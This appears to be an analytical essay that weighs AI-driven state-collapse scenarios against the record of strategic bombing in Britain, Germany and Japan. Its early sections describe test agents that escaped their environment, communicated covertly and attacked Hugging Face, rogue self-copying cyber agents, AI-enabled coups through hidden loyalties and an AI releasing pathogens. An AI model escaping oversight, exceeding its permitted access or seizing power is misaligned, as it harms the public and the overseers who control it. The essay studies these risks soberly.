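# Could AI-Enabled Attacks Make a State Collapse? The Scenarios Tested Against Bombing, Blockade and Infrastructure Attack

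## What AI collapse scenarios claim and what would count as collapse

Several writers on AI risk have described how AI could bring down a country by hacking everything connected to the internet, cutting off electricity and water, spreading an engineered disease, or helping a small group seize the state. The scenarios take anywhere from hours to decades, and "bring down" means something different in nearly every one. Many also rest on the assumption that a modern society without essential services will soon stop working as a state. That idea is much older than AI, and air forces, navies and saboteurs have been testing it on real countries for about a century.

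The most prominent recent warning came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he worried that within 6 to 12 months an agent swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". An agent swarm is a large number of AI agents acting together with little human direction. A botnet is a network of computers that an attacker controls without their owners' knowledge. Amodei put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

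Amodei was extrapolating from an incident that had come to light that summer. During security tests at the AI company OpenAI, agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, later found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to test the limits of their abilities, and the attack did little harm. Amodei thinks a much more capable swarm that strayed just as far from its makers' intentions could have done catastrophic damage.

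Amodei's claim was narrower than the panic that followed it. He wrote that a swarm might become capable of the takeover, but he did not predict one. In that passage he counted the harm in dollars and did not mention blackouts, deaths or falling governments. Three hundred billion dollars is about one per cent of what the American economy produces in a year. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, noted that he gave few specifics about how a takeover would play out, and some of the security specialists Sabin interviewed doubted that anyone could take over the whole internet. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it, and that the right choices could make the risks very small.

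Readers tend to fill in the rest of the scenario themselves. They assume that without the internet payments would stop, that without payments the shops would have no food, and that without food public order would break down. Each step is a separate empirical claim, and people have long made similar claims about other weapons.

### Four outcomes that people call collapse

A good part of the disagreement over these scenarios comes from sliding between outcomes that differ in kind.

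*Service disruption* is the loss of power, water, payments, transport or communications while the government still functions. On 28 April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity around midday. Trains stopped and card payments failed. Both governments kept meeting, broadcasting and deploying police, and most people had power again by the next morning.

*Coercion* is making a government give in to a demand. In June 1999, after 78 days of NATO bombing, Yugoslav President Slobodan Milošević agreed to pull his forces out of Kosovo. He stayed in office for another sixteen months. The coercer usually needs the government to keep functioning, because someone has to order the withdrawal and have the army carry it out.

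*Government loss of control* means that a government can no longer get its armed forces and police to obey, or can no longer get its orders carried out over most of its territory, for weeks or longer. Afghanistan in August 2021 is a clear case, because soldiers and police across the country surrendered or went home, the president fled, and the Taliban entered Kabul. The definition depends on obedience, so a government can still be in control of a country that lacks heat, food and electricity. The minimum of weeks excludes short episodes such as the failed Turkish coup of July 2016, when part of the army disobeyed for a night.

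*Societal collapse* is a lasting, large loss of the organised services and institutions that a population depends on. It goes beyond the fall of a government. In the decades after Roman rule ended in Britain around 410, coins stopped circulating, the big potteries closed and most towns emptied. Afghanistan changed governments within two weeks in 2021 and its economy shrank badly, but it kept its ministries, markets and phone networks.

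Some authors use a larger unit still. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a failure-mode analysis (a step-by-step study of what could go wrong), defines civilisational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the capacities that sustain contemporary *global* civilisation. It proposes no numerical threshold. It separates how long a collapse lasts from whether people can ever recover from it, since a society might recover after generations in a reduced state.

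### Five steps from an attack to a fallen state

The strongest claim in this literature is that AI-enabled attacks could make a state collapse within days or weeks. The claim has five steps: attack, damage, lost services, hardship and loss of government control.

In the attack, a person or an AI system gains access to a target or releases a weapon. The attack does damage by breaking machines, destroying records or making people ill. Services stop when spare capacity and repairs cannot make up for the damage. Hardship follows as people use up their reserves of water, food, medicine and cash. Finally, the government loses control, because soldiers and police stop obeying or because its orders no longer have any effect in most of the country.

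Each step can happen without the next. An intruder may steal files from a power company and never reach its operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as generators and pumps. Engineers may route electricity around a wrecked substation. Households may get through a week of closed shops on what they have at home. People may go hungry for a long time under a government whose army stays loyal. Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same standard to arguments about human extinction. They hold that every transition in such a pathway needs its own argument, and that evidence for one transition does not carry over to the whole pathway.

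The probability that an attack ends in loss of government control is the product of four probabilities: that the attack causes damage, that the damage stops services, that the stoppage causes serious hardship, and that the hardship breaks the government's hold. If each is 50 per cent, the result is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. Multiplying them is valid even where the steps share causes, provided that each probability is estimated assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. The calculation leaves out any route that skips steps, and a pathogen or a coup skips several.

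How long the damage lasts depends mainly on the repair rate, the share of damaged capacity that crews restore in a given period. If an attack disables 80 per cent of a country's electricity supply and crews restore a fifth of the outstanding damage each day, then 0.8 × 0.8⁷, or about 17 per cent, is still out after a week. If they restore 2 per cent a day, about 69 per cent is still out. If the attacks continue, disabling a share *a* of the working capacity each day while crews restore a share *r* of the broken capacity, the share out of service, *D*, settles where *a*(1 − *D*) = *rD*, which gives *D* = *a*/(*a* + *r*). To keep half of a grid down, the attacker must therefore disable the same share of working capacity each day as crews restore of broken capacity. Any prediction of collapse within weeks rests on an assumption about the repair rate, even if that assumption is unstated.

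### Attacks through networks

Amodei's scenario imagines a swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, that targets every computer with an internet connection. He estimates that this ability might arrive in 6 to 12 months, but the passage gives no figure for how long the takeover would last. The scenario ends with a persistent botnet and very large financial damage. Amodei has real evidence for the attack step, since agents did coordinate and did break into systems that nobody had asked them to touch. For the damage, he gives a dollar estimate. Any later steps toward state collapse are the reader's additions. One of them, disabling the hijacked machines, fits poorly with a persistent botnet, because whoever runs it needs those machines to stay switched on. An attacker could seize the machines first and disable them later, but that is a further decision, and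 anyone who thinks a swarm would make it needs to give a reason.

An earlier work on national security, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), brings in electricity and water. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They start from AI that can search for software flaws without tiring, adapt to defences and coordinate attacks on many targets at once. They worry that terrorists or small hostile states could use such tools to do what only governments can do now, and that a great power might build a cyberweapon able to destroy a rival's critical infrastructure suddenly and comprehensively.

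Their most careful argument is about why defenders lag. Infrastructure operators often leave known flaws in place for years because the plant can't stop for an update, the software's maker has gone out of business, or the rest of the equipment only works with the old version. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. The one important fact they give about repair is that large transformers can take years to replace. They assume that attackers who gain access will cause lasting physical damage at many sites at once. They also worry that nobody would know whom to blame, and that great powers might escalate against each other in the confusion. A cyberattack could then lead to catastrophe through war, even if it caused no hunger.

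In the great-power version described by Hendrycks and colleagues, the outcome is large-scale coercion. They write that a state with such a weapon could "project power widely and subdue adversaries" while nuclear deterrence stayed in place. They do not trace how a population's loss of electricity would leave its government without an army, and they hardly need to, because a subdued adversary still has a government, one that gives in.

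Part of their starting forecast has already happened. They wrote in 2025 that only highly skilled operatives or states could attack infrastructure in a sophisticated way. By September 2026, Sabin reported, researchers at Google and Anthropic had described both state-backed and criminal hackers using swarms to automate their attacks. Sabin lists surveillance, extortion and the discovery of unknown software flaws as the uses, so the new evidence concerns gaining access to systems much more than damaging equipment such as turbines.

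In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar, of the Australian National University, describe a scenario that requires less advanced AI than that of Hendrycks and colleagues. They think states can build autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyber operations long before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly everything. They expect states to aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening to cut off civilians is a strong means of coercion. A small power might also want an agent that would retaliate by itself if an enemy killed the country's leaders. In their scenario, the state then loses control of its agent, which copies itself around the world and stores pieces of itself redundantly, so that when defenders clear one machine, others restore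 what was lost.

When Dubber and Lazar wrote in June 2025, AI tools could already help with every stage of an intrusion except making reliable independent decisions about the final, damaging action. They described a dependable coordinating component as possible but not yet real. A year later, agents divided up work among themselves in the Hugging Face attack, which makes that gap look much smaller.

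They also answer the objections they expect. One is that autonomous agents are too brittle. They reply that network traffic follows well-specified rules, and that even WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 worms that could not adapt, did more than 14 billion dollars of damage. Amodei's figure is over ten times that. Another objection is that defenders would notice such bulky software copying itself, and they respond by listing thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that nobody caught in time. They doubt that a treaty would help, because a state cannot prove what it holds without making it useless. They concede that running a large model across scattered, unreliable machines would be slow, and guess that the technique lags current abilities by a few years.

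Those arguments concern the attack and its persistence. Dubber and Lazar expect a deliberately slow attack, in which a hidden presence activates now and then, rather than a single dramatic event. Their endpoint is "catastrophic risk", a term they take from the jurist Richard Posner for events that inflict enormous losses. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, in which no government fell, is near the bottom of that scale. They assume that infected systems would lead to mass harm, but their own remedies suggest how that might be prevented. They recommend manual overrides, separated networks and paper backups, which would keep water and power going by hand.

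RAND, an American policy research organisation, turned a similar idea into a game. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times with different players. In each two-hour session, 10 to 16 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. At the start, a massive cyberattack has hit the United States and nobody can establish who did it. About a week later in game time, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents, with no known motive, which are spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide and undermining economies, militaries and society. The agents control robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies.

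The designers wrote the attack, the damage and the spread into the script, so the players never tested whether any of it could happen. The sessions do offer evidence about how people might respond. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that current American capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI was responsible, because the agents had spread so far. They asked for ways to analyse AI systems quickly, tougher infrastructure with backup communications, and a plan made in advance. Smith and colleagues leave the endpoint open. Their format also assumes a working government, in which the council meets, its staff bring it options, and there is a president to advise. A version in which half the council cannot be reached and the National Guard has gone home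 would address the question of collapse more directly.

### A pathogen, a coup and a slow handover

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a dated story about the near future with two endings. In the darker ending, a superintelligent AI has won the trust of the American and Chinese governments and built up a large robot workforce. In 2030 it releases engineered pathogens that spread unnoticed and then kill most people within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors. The attack targets all of humanity and ends in extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch a shorter scenario in which one person releases a capable AI without safeguards, and it takes over robots and uses them to spread disease.

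A pathogen changes the order of the steps. It harms people directly, and services then stop because the people who run them are ill or dead. Loss of government control needs no separate argument if nearly everyone dies, but it does if a tenth of the population dies. The AI Futures Project argues at length for the early arrival of very capable AI, but only narrates the pathogen's manufacture, release and perfect worldwide spread. Hendrycks and colleagues support the design step by pointing out that some AI systems already beat experts on tests of virology knowledge. Sienicki and Sienicki object that doing better on an information task does not establish success in a laboratory. They add that people live far apart and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so an extinction argument has to explain why nobody survives.

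In an AI-assisted coup, by contrast, everything except the government may go on working. People who seize states by force have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that need. In their account, a head of state could fill the armed forces with AI systems loyal to him personally, someone inside an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the government then adopts, or a small group could keep for itself the most capable AI for strategy, weapons or hacking.

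In a coup scenario, the target is the chain of command. The seizure of power might take days, as in ordinary coups, though in most versions it comes only after a government has put AI deep into its armed forces. The attackers can take power without first causing infrastructure failures or shortages. Whether this counts as government loss of control depends on who is plotting. It does if outsiders overthrow the government, but a president who uses AI to abolish elections has more control than before, which is a different kind of disaster. The argument assumes that governments will hand over armed force to AI systems before anyone has learned to check those systems for hidden loyalties.

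Gradual disempowerment is the slowest of the scenarios. Jan Kulveit and colleagues named it in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In Dubber and Lazar's summary, incremental advances in AI, without any sudden leap or open hostility, wear away human influence over the economy, culture and government because those systems come to need people less. Hendrycks and colleagues describe much the same process as "erosion of control". In their account, firms that refuse to let AI make decisions lose to firms that allow it, armies face the same pressure, and authority passes to AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions".

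The scenario starts with AI good enough to replace managers and officials, and it unfolds over years or decades. It has no attacker and no particular target, and services may improve throughout. The account includes an argument for the competitive pressure but assumes that people never collectively take decisions back, although they often have done so with other technologies when they disliked the results. One part of the account does connect with the five steps. Hendrycks and colleagues expect essential infrastructure to become so entangled with AI that nobody could remove the AI without risking collapse. A government that shut it down would then be cutting off its own water and power.

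### The case for a fast collapse

People who expect a rapid collapse have a serious objection to all the historical comparisons, which is that every past campaign had limits that AI may lift. Bombers reached a few cities a night, and the cities they missed sent food, firemen and spare parts to the cities they hit. Skilled hackers were scarce, and each operation took a team of them months. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a January essay, describes a system that could remove these limits, made up of millions of copies of a model more able than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, alone or together. Such a system could prepare attacks on every power company in a country in parallel and launch them in the same minute, leaving no undamaged region to help the others. Amodei says that nothing in the essay "is intended to communicate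 certainty or even likelihood".

Shared software adds to the scale of an attack. Many systems can fail at once because they share a weakness, which engineers call common-mode failure, or one system's failure can bring down others that depend on it, which they call cascading failure. A modern country is exposed to both because its hospitals, banks and water companies buy from the same few software suppliers and all need electricity. One security executive told Sabin that agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect.

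Modern cities also keep small reserves. Supermarkets restock daily and store little on site, hospitals have only a few days of generator fuel, and most households in rich countries store no water. In 1940, city households had coal in the cellar and cash at home. If reserves last four days, they cover a three-day outage but not a ten-day one, so an attacker needs to delay repairs by only about a week.

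The repair rate may also fall, because the outage deprives crews of the phones, fuel, parts and pay they need. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a loop in which a communications failure slows the emergency response, and the slower response prolongs the failure. The earlier example began with an 80 per cent outage and crews who could restore a fifth of the damage each day at full strength. If their speed is instead proportional to the share of the system still working, about half the system is still out after a week, rather than 17 per cent. If an attacker also breaks things as fast as full-strength crews could repair them, the outage no longer settles at half the system but grows towards total failure.

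I would put the weight of this case, if it holds, on the middle of the chain.

 

AI's speed and scale help an attacker gain access, cause damage and prevent repairs. Amodei notes that even there, the response time of the physical world, or of the software an AI works with, may slow it down. Whether hardship then leads to the state losing control depends on what soldiers, police and officials do when their own families are short of food, and faster computing does not make conscripts desert sooner.

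The fall of a state also falls short of the worst outcomes in this literature. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even widespread failure across electricity, communications, finance, health care and water would not by itself establish an existential outcome, meaning human extinction, an irreversible collapse, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Establishing one would also require an explanation of why the survivors could not rebuild. They write the existential risk from a catastrophe as *p*(1 − *Q*), where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe and *Q* is the probability that humanity avoids all three outcomes if it happens. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 95 per cent chance of avoiding those outcomes, the existential risk is 0.5 per cent.

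A claim that only a single state could fall within weeks is easier to support, because the loss need not be permanent or worldwide. But it still requires hardship to lead to disobedience, and there is a long record of evidence on whether it does, beginning with the air forces that tried to break a country's will by bombing its cities.

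## Bombing cities to break a country's will

Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, set out the idea in its purest form in *The Command of the Air* (1921). He thought nothing could reliably stop a fleet of bombers. In the first hours of a war, the bombers would drop explosives on the enemy's cities to break open the buildings, incendiaries to set them on fire and poison gas to keep firefighters away. He expected the residents to rise up and demand peace, perhaps before their army had finished mobilising.

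Soldiers had a strong motive for believing that bombing could break a country's will. *Collections* (2022), on the history blog ACOUP, traces strategic bombing to the trench stalemate of the First World War, which every army was desperate to avoid repeating. Between the wars, Britain also used aircraft to force rebels in Iraq and Afghanistan to give up. The historian Thomas Hippler sees this colonial policing as the model for the great bombing campaigns that followed, according to a New Statesman review of his book (2017).

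Douhet's argument has the same steps as the AI scenarios, with bombers in place of agents. He was more explicit about the last step, saying that the country's own citizens would bring down the government.

The government history page *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015) records that German raids killed 1,413 people in Britain during that war. A single attack on London in June 1917 killed 162 of them. Britain's Air Staff calculated from the raids of 1917 and 1918 that a ton of bombs would cause fifty casualties. Richard Titmuss's *The Expected Consequences* (1950), a chapter of the official history of wartime social policy, traces how officials used that figure. Each time the Air Staff raised its estimate of the tonnage Germany could drop, other departments multiplied the new tonnage by fifty. By 1937 most senior officials in those departments no longer knew where the fifty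 had come from.

That year the Committee of Imperial Defence assumed a sixty-day attack that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. The Ministry of Health estimated that it would need between one million and 2.8 million hospital beds, and in April 1939 it sent local authorities a million burial forms.

The forecasts about behaviour were worse. In 1938 a group of eminent psychiatrists told the ministry that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's figures, that meant three to four million cases of panic, hysteria and other neuroses in the first six months. London's police commissioner asked for 17,000 regular troops, on top of 20,000 reserve constables, to control the crowds fleeing the city. Harold James quotes Clement Attlee, the Labour leader, as saying that another world war "would mean the end of civilisation".

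Titmuss searched thousands of government papers for the evidence behind the fear of panic and found little except instinct. One of the few pieces of evidence was that as many as 300,000 Londoners sheltered in the Underground on a single night in the winter of 1917–18. Officials took this as a sign of weak nerves, but it was also a sensible response to bombing when the government had built no shelters.

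### What the Blitz did

The Blitz, the German bombing of British cities between September 1940 and May 1941, killed 41,480 people, according to *The Blitz*, a short history of the campaign. The toll for 1940 and 1941 as a whole was about 43,000.

The planners overestimated the deaths per ton of bombs far more than they overestimated the pace of bombing. At fifty casualties a ton, their forecast of 1.8 million casualties in sixty days implies 36,000 tons of bombs and about 17 deaths per ton. German aircraft dropped some 58,000 tonnes in 1940 and 1941, much more slowly than the planners had feared, and killed about three people for every four tonnes. At that number of deaths per tonne, the sixty-day attack would have killed about 27,000 people. The figure of fifty casualties a ton came from a handful of raids that caught people in the open, in a city with few shelters. By 1940 Britain had sirens,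 a blackout and garden shelters, and a large share of its city children were in the countryside.

The mass breakdown did not happen either. A 1950 review of Titmuss's book, *Problems of Social Policy*, reports no dramatic increase in mental illness, fewer suicides, and a drop of more than half in the statistics for drunkenness. The planners had thought of civilians as an army without discipline, but most had families, neighbours and jobs. Hundreds of thousands also helped in the defence as wardens, fire-watchers and ambulance drivers. *The Psychologist*, a British professional magazine, notes that the surgeon Wilfred Trotter, who wrote on crowd behaviour, had suggested holding people together by finding roles for civilians and reducing class inequality.

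Croft (2016), in a doctoral thesis on wartime psychiatry, argues that official definitions helped produce the low count of psychological casualties. Doctors had to decide which reactions were normal, and government policy on health and pensions influenced those decisions. The figures are therefore better evidence that people kept functioning than that they were unharmed. Titmuss pointed out that events might not have refuted the planners so emphatically if the attack had been as early and as devastating as they feared. Casualties in Britain never came close to the forecast, so the Blitz could not show how a population would behave under losses on that scale.

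Germany and Japan came much closer.

### Germany: low morale, working factories

In November 1944 the American government set up the US Strategic Bombing Survey, with 300 civilians and 850 military staff, to find out what strategic bombing had achieved. Its teams followed the armies into Germany, inspected several hundred plants and cities, interrogated nearly all the surviving German leaders and collected records. *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1945) estimates that the bombs killed at least 305,000 civilians in Germany, wounded 780,000 and made 7.5 million homeless.

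For *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947), the Survey interviewed 3,711 civilians in 34 towns in June and July 1945. Some of the towns had not been bombed and one had been hit with nearly 50,000 tons of bombs, so the researchers could compare morale at different levels of attack. They checked the answers against secret morale reports by Nazi officials and a sample of 2,200 captured letters.

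Bombing lowered German morale considerably. People in bombed towns were more fearful, more distrustful of their leaders and more willing to surrender than people in unbombed towns, and by the beginning of 1944 three-quarters of Germans thought the war was lost. Much of their anger was at the Nazi regime for starting the air war and failing to stop the raids. These findings do not support the common belief that bombing stiffens a population's resolve. Morale was much lower in lightly bombed towns than in unbombed ones, but it was no lower in the most heavily bombed towns than in towns of similar size that had been bombed much less.

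Bombing had a modest effect on work for most of the war. German armaments firms lost about 15 per cent of their planned hours in September 1944, and air raids directly caused less than five percentage points of that. The rest was mainly sickness, leave and lateness, some of it no doubt an excuse. Eleven British war plants had lost 7.4 per cent of hours, from all causes, during part of the Blitz. German losses approached 20 per cent only in the last months of the war. Those who turned up also did perhaps 10 per cent less work, because they were tired, nervous or saw no point in hurrying. Krupp, in heavily bombed Essen, reported unauthorised absence of 2 per cent or less until the end of the war.

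People who wanted the war to end and blamed their own government still went to work for it, partly out of fear. In 1944 the Gestapo arrested about one German adult in 1,200 for a political or religious offence, and courts passed more death sentences every year. Habit, nationalism and dread of defeat also kept people working. Other reasons were more practical and would apply in a less repressive state. A factory job brought in wages and food rations, and a family that had just lost its home needed the authorities more than before, for a bed, clothes and new ration cards. Grief and exhaustion left people with little energy to revolt, and the Survey found that apathy after the heaviest raids made them easier to control.

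Germans who thought the war was lost also struggled to coordinate. They could hardly tell whether their neighbours would join them in the street, and striking alone in a police state was likely to get them killed. Instead, they spread rumours, listened to foreign radio broadcasts and grumbled. Most cities had opposition groups, but only 4 of 58 informed witnesses in five heavily bombed cities could name a specific act of sabotage. Army officers made the one serious attempt to overthrow Hitler, in July 1944, and it failed because most of the army and police kept obeying him.

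The Survey judged that German diets also remained nutritionally adequate throughout the war, with about as many calories as British ones. Some 20 million people lost water, gas or electricity, many of them for long periods, and were miserable but not starving.

Factories recovered faster than expected. Over several nights in late July and early August 1943, the Royal Air Force burned down about a third of Hamburg's housing. German estimates at the time put the dead at 60,000 to 100,000, though historians now think the number was closer to 40,000. Armaments minister Albert Speer told Hitler that more attacks of this kind might soon end the war. But most of Hamburg's plants were on the edge of the city and escaped serious damage, and by the end of the year its industry was working at roughly 80 per cent of its earlier level. The Survey's analysis of ten bombed cities also found a moderate setback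 followed by substantial recovery within a few weeks. Towns could call in fire crews from their neighbours and from mobile reserves, and an undamaged region was nearly always within reach. The RAF never managed to inflict damage on Hamburg's scale on several large cities in quick succession.

German arms production rose threefold under Speer and peaked in 1944, the year of the heaviest bombing up to then. The air force accepted 15,596 aircraft in 1942 and 39,807 in 1944. Tank output reached its wartime high in December 1944. The Survey attributed the increase to spare capacity. Because Hitler had planned for short wars, much of German industry still worked a single shift, employed few women and had more machinery than it used. When bombs flattened a factory, the machine tools often survived under the rubble, and managers moved them elsewhere.

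The rising output does not show that bombing had no effect, since a country can produce more under bombing and still produce less than it would have without it. The economic historian Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that the 1943 raids on the Ruhr halted the growth of German arms production for months. The Survey's directors also disagreed with one another. According to the encyclopaedia article *Strategic Bombing Survey (Europe)*, Galbraith had to fight to publish his findings on the German economy without changes that would have hidden the main points.

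### When bombing did wreck an economy

The case for air power is much stronger for the last year of the war, when the Allies shifted their focus from cities and finished products to targets that everything else depended on.

From May 1944 the Allies bombed the synthetic oil plants that made nearly all of Germany's aviation petrol. Output fell from 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 by September. German pilots got less training, and in early 1945 Soviet troops overran 1,200 German tanks that had run out of petrol at a bridgehead on the Vistula.

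Bombers shut down Leuna, the largest plant, on 12 May, and several thousand men had it partly working again in about ten days. After another raid on 28 May they had it running within a week and at 75 per cent of capacity by early July. It took 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs to hold Leuna to an average of 9 per cent of capacity until the end of the war. If the share of capacity lost is *a*/(*a* + *r*), where *a* is the bombers' daily rate of damage and *r* is the crews' repair rate, an outage of 91 per cent means that *a* was about ten times *r*. The Allies could keep that up only because they had beaten the German air force and could return whenever the weather allowed. AI agents might make repeated attacks much easier, but each attack would still have to break something that takes days to mend.

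The attacks on transport were decisive. In September and October 1944 the bombers turned to rail yards, bridges and canals. Weekly freight loadings fell from about 900,000 wagons in August to 550,000 before Christmas and 214,000 in the first week of March 1945. Coal made up about 40 per cent of railway traffic, and nearly everything in Germany ran on it, including the locomotives. As deliveries failed, the railways seized coal from their own customers to keep the trains moving, and by March some divisions in the south had less than a day's supply. The failure cascaded through industry, where output held up quite well until November and then fell week after week in nearly every sector. In mid-March Speer told Hitler that the economy would inevitably collapse within four to eight weeks.

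The Survey concluded that attacks on services that supplied other industries did the most damage, and that no indispensable industry stayed shut after a single attack. It also thought the Allies had missed a similar chance by never making the German power system a target. Russia has targeted Ukraine's power system.

This is the strongest historical precedent for the AI scenarios that involve electricity, payments or widely used software. It took about six months of nearly unopposed attack, with 481,400 tons of bombs dropped in the second half of 1944, compared with 150,700 in all of 1943. Germany was also losing territory on both fronts, which accounted for nearly a third of the fall in steel output. Harrison and Voth (2024) argue in *War of attrition* that Allied economic warfare against Germany largely succeeded, but that its effects appeared only in combination with battlefield losses.

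Germany's government lasted longer than its economy. The Survey believed that a lack of supplies would have forced the army to stop effective fighting within a few months. This may be right, but it can't be checked because ground troops arrived first. The morale study found that low morale finally led to widespread behaviour that hurt the war effort in the closing months. It attributed this to several disasters at once, including the approaching defeat, the loss of German land and administrative chaos. Even then, the government lost control mostly where foreign armies took over. Hitler killed himself on 30 April 1945 with Soviet soldiers a few streets away. Eight days later his successor's representatives signed a surrender, and most German troops obeyed it.

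### Japan: a government that gave in and kept governing

By the summer of 1945 Japan was in a worse state than Germany had been in for most of the war. American submarines, aircraft and mines had cut off most of its imports, and incendiary raids had burned city after city since March. Electricity and coal use had halved since 1944, and industrial output was about 40 per cent of its peak. The Survey described the economy as destroyed twice over, since the bombers were often hitting refineries without oil and steel mills without ore. Average food intake had fallen to 1,680 calories a day, from 2,000 before the war. More than 8.5 million people had left the cities.

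The raids killed about 330,000 people, according to official Japanese figures. The Survey estimated about 900,000 from its own sample of households. The gap shows how uncertain these measurements are, even when a well-funded team has access to the whole country.

In June 1944 about 2 per cent of Japanese people thought their country would probably lose. A year later 46 per cent doubted victory, and just before the surrender 68 per cent did. For the Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on Japanese Morale* (1947), interviewers of Japanese ancestry asked about 3,150 people a standard set of questions late in 1945. Air attack was the most common reason people gave for losing the will to go on. Industry lost more than 40 per cent of working hours in July 1945, including time lost to sickness, air-raid alarms and idle plants, compared with 20 per cent in 1944.

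The Japanese did not revolt. The Survey found people obsessed with solving their own urgent problems, above all finding food and somewhere safe to sleep. They criticised their leaders more openly but mostly spared the Emperor. The Survey judged that most would have passively faced death if he had ordered them to fight on.

Historians still disagree about why Japan surrendered, and the timing of events makes the question unusually hard. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August and invaded Manchuria the next day, hours before a second bomb hit Nagasaki. The six men of the Supreme War Direction Council, who had to agree on any peace, remained evenly split. The prime minister and two allies wanted to accept the Allied terms, while the army minister and both chiefs of staff held out for conditions. The Emperor broke the tie in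 the early hours of 10 August.

Those who credit the atomic bombs with Japan's surrender note that the prime minister used the fear of more of them to bring the Emperor into the argument, against custom. The Emperor's broadcast to the nation also mentioned the enemy's cruel new weapon. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), gives more weight to the Soviet attack. Japanese leaders had hoped Moscow would mediate a better peace, and the invasion ended that hope and threatened them with Soviet occupation. The Emperor's message to the armed forces on 17 August mentioned the Soviet entry into the war but not the bomb.

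The Survey favoured blockade and conventional bombing as the explanation for Japan's surrender. It judged that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by November, even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry into the war or a planned invasion. Critics say this conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The historian Barton Bernstein reread the Survey's interrogations and found that several Japanese leaders had expected to fight on.

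The two atomic bombs and the Soviet invasion came within four days of one another, and they struck a Japan already short of food, fuel and ships. With one case and so many causes, no one can confidently say what percentage of the surrender each explains. But the competing explanations all concern what a handful of men decided, which matters for the question of state collapse. Public despair mattered because the rulers were afraid of it. Officials who wanted peace used the fear of unrest as an argument, and they counted on a weary public not to support a military coup. The rulers surrendered while they still controlled the country, partly to avoid losing that control.

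A group of officers did attempt a coup on the night of 14 August, and it is the best test of obedience in the episode. They murdered the general commanding the Imperial Guards, occupied the palace and searched for the recording of the Emperor's surrender speech. The regional army command refused to join them, and the coup had failed by morning. Japan then had about two million troops and more than 9,000 aircraft in the home islands, and the troops laid down their arms when ordered to.

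Trains were running through Hiroshima again two days after the bomb. The American occupation governed through the existing Japanese ministries. In November 1945, the Survey took names for its interviews from the lists of local ration boards, which were still recording where people lived and how much rice each was due.

Japan in 1945 suffered severe service disruption, then hardship, and then coercion, but its government did not lose control. Bombing may have helped unseat Italy's government in 1943, when the king dismissed Mussolini soon after the first big air raid on Rome, although Allied troops had by then landed in Sicily.

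### Counting the campaigns

Because single cases are open to dispute, political scientists have compared many. Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996) examines more than thirty air campaigns, including those against Germany, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. It distinguishes two ways bombing might coerce a government. *Punishment* means hurting civilians or the civilian economy until the government or its people cannot bear any more. *Denial* means showing the government that its armed forces cannot achieve their aims, so that holding out would only add to its losses. Pape found that coercion succeeded most often through denial. Looking back on the book, he wrote that punishment "is rarely, if ever, effective", and that decapitation, meaning killing or seizing the leaders, was not the route to success either.

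A government whose cities are being bombed weighs its people's suffering against whatever it is fighting for. It usually holds out, because it values its goal more and tends to suffer less than its people do. But a government that can no longer win gains nothing by refusing to surrender. On this account, the fall of the Netherlands in May 1940 doesn't contradict Pape. The Dutch commander surrendered hours after German bombers had destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, with Utrecht also under threat, but his army was already close to defeat.

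In *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001), Horowitz and Reiter tested similar ideas statistically on every attempt at coercion by air power that they could identify between 1917 and 1999. They counted 53 cases, of which 19 (36 per cent) succeeded, as quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). They used a probit model, which estimates how much each factor changes the probability of success while holding the others constant. Attempts succeeded more often when the target was militarily vulnerable, and less often when the attacker demanded a change of leadership. The vulnerability of the target's civilians made no difference, nor did whether the target was a democracy.

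That last result is the closest to state collapse, and it suggests that bombing is least effective at causing the outcome described in the AI scenarios. However, both studies were designed to measure whether governments gave in, not whether they lost control.

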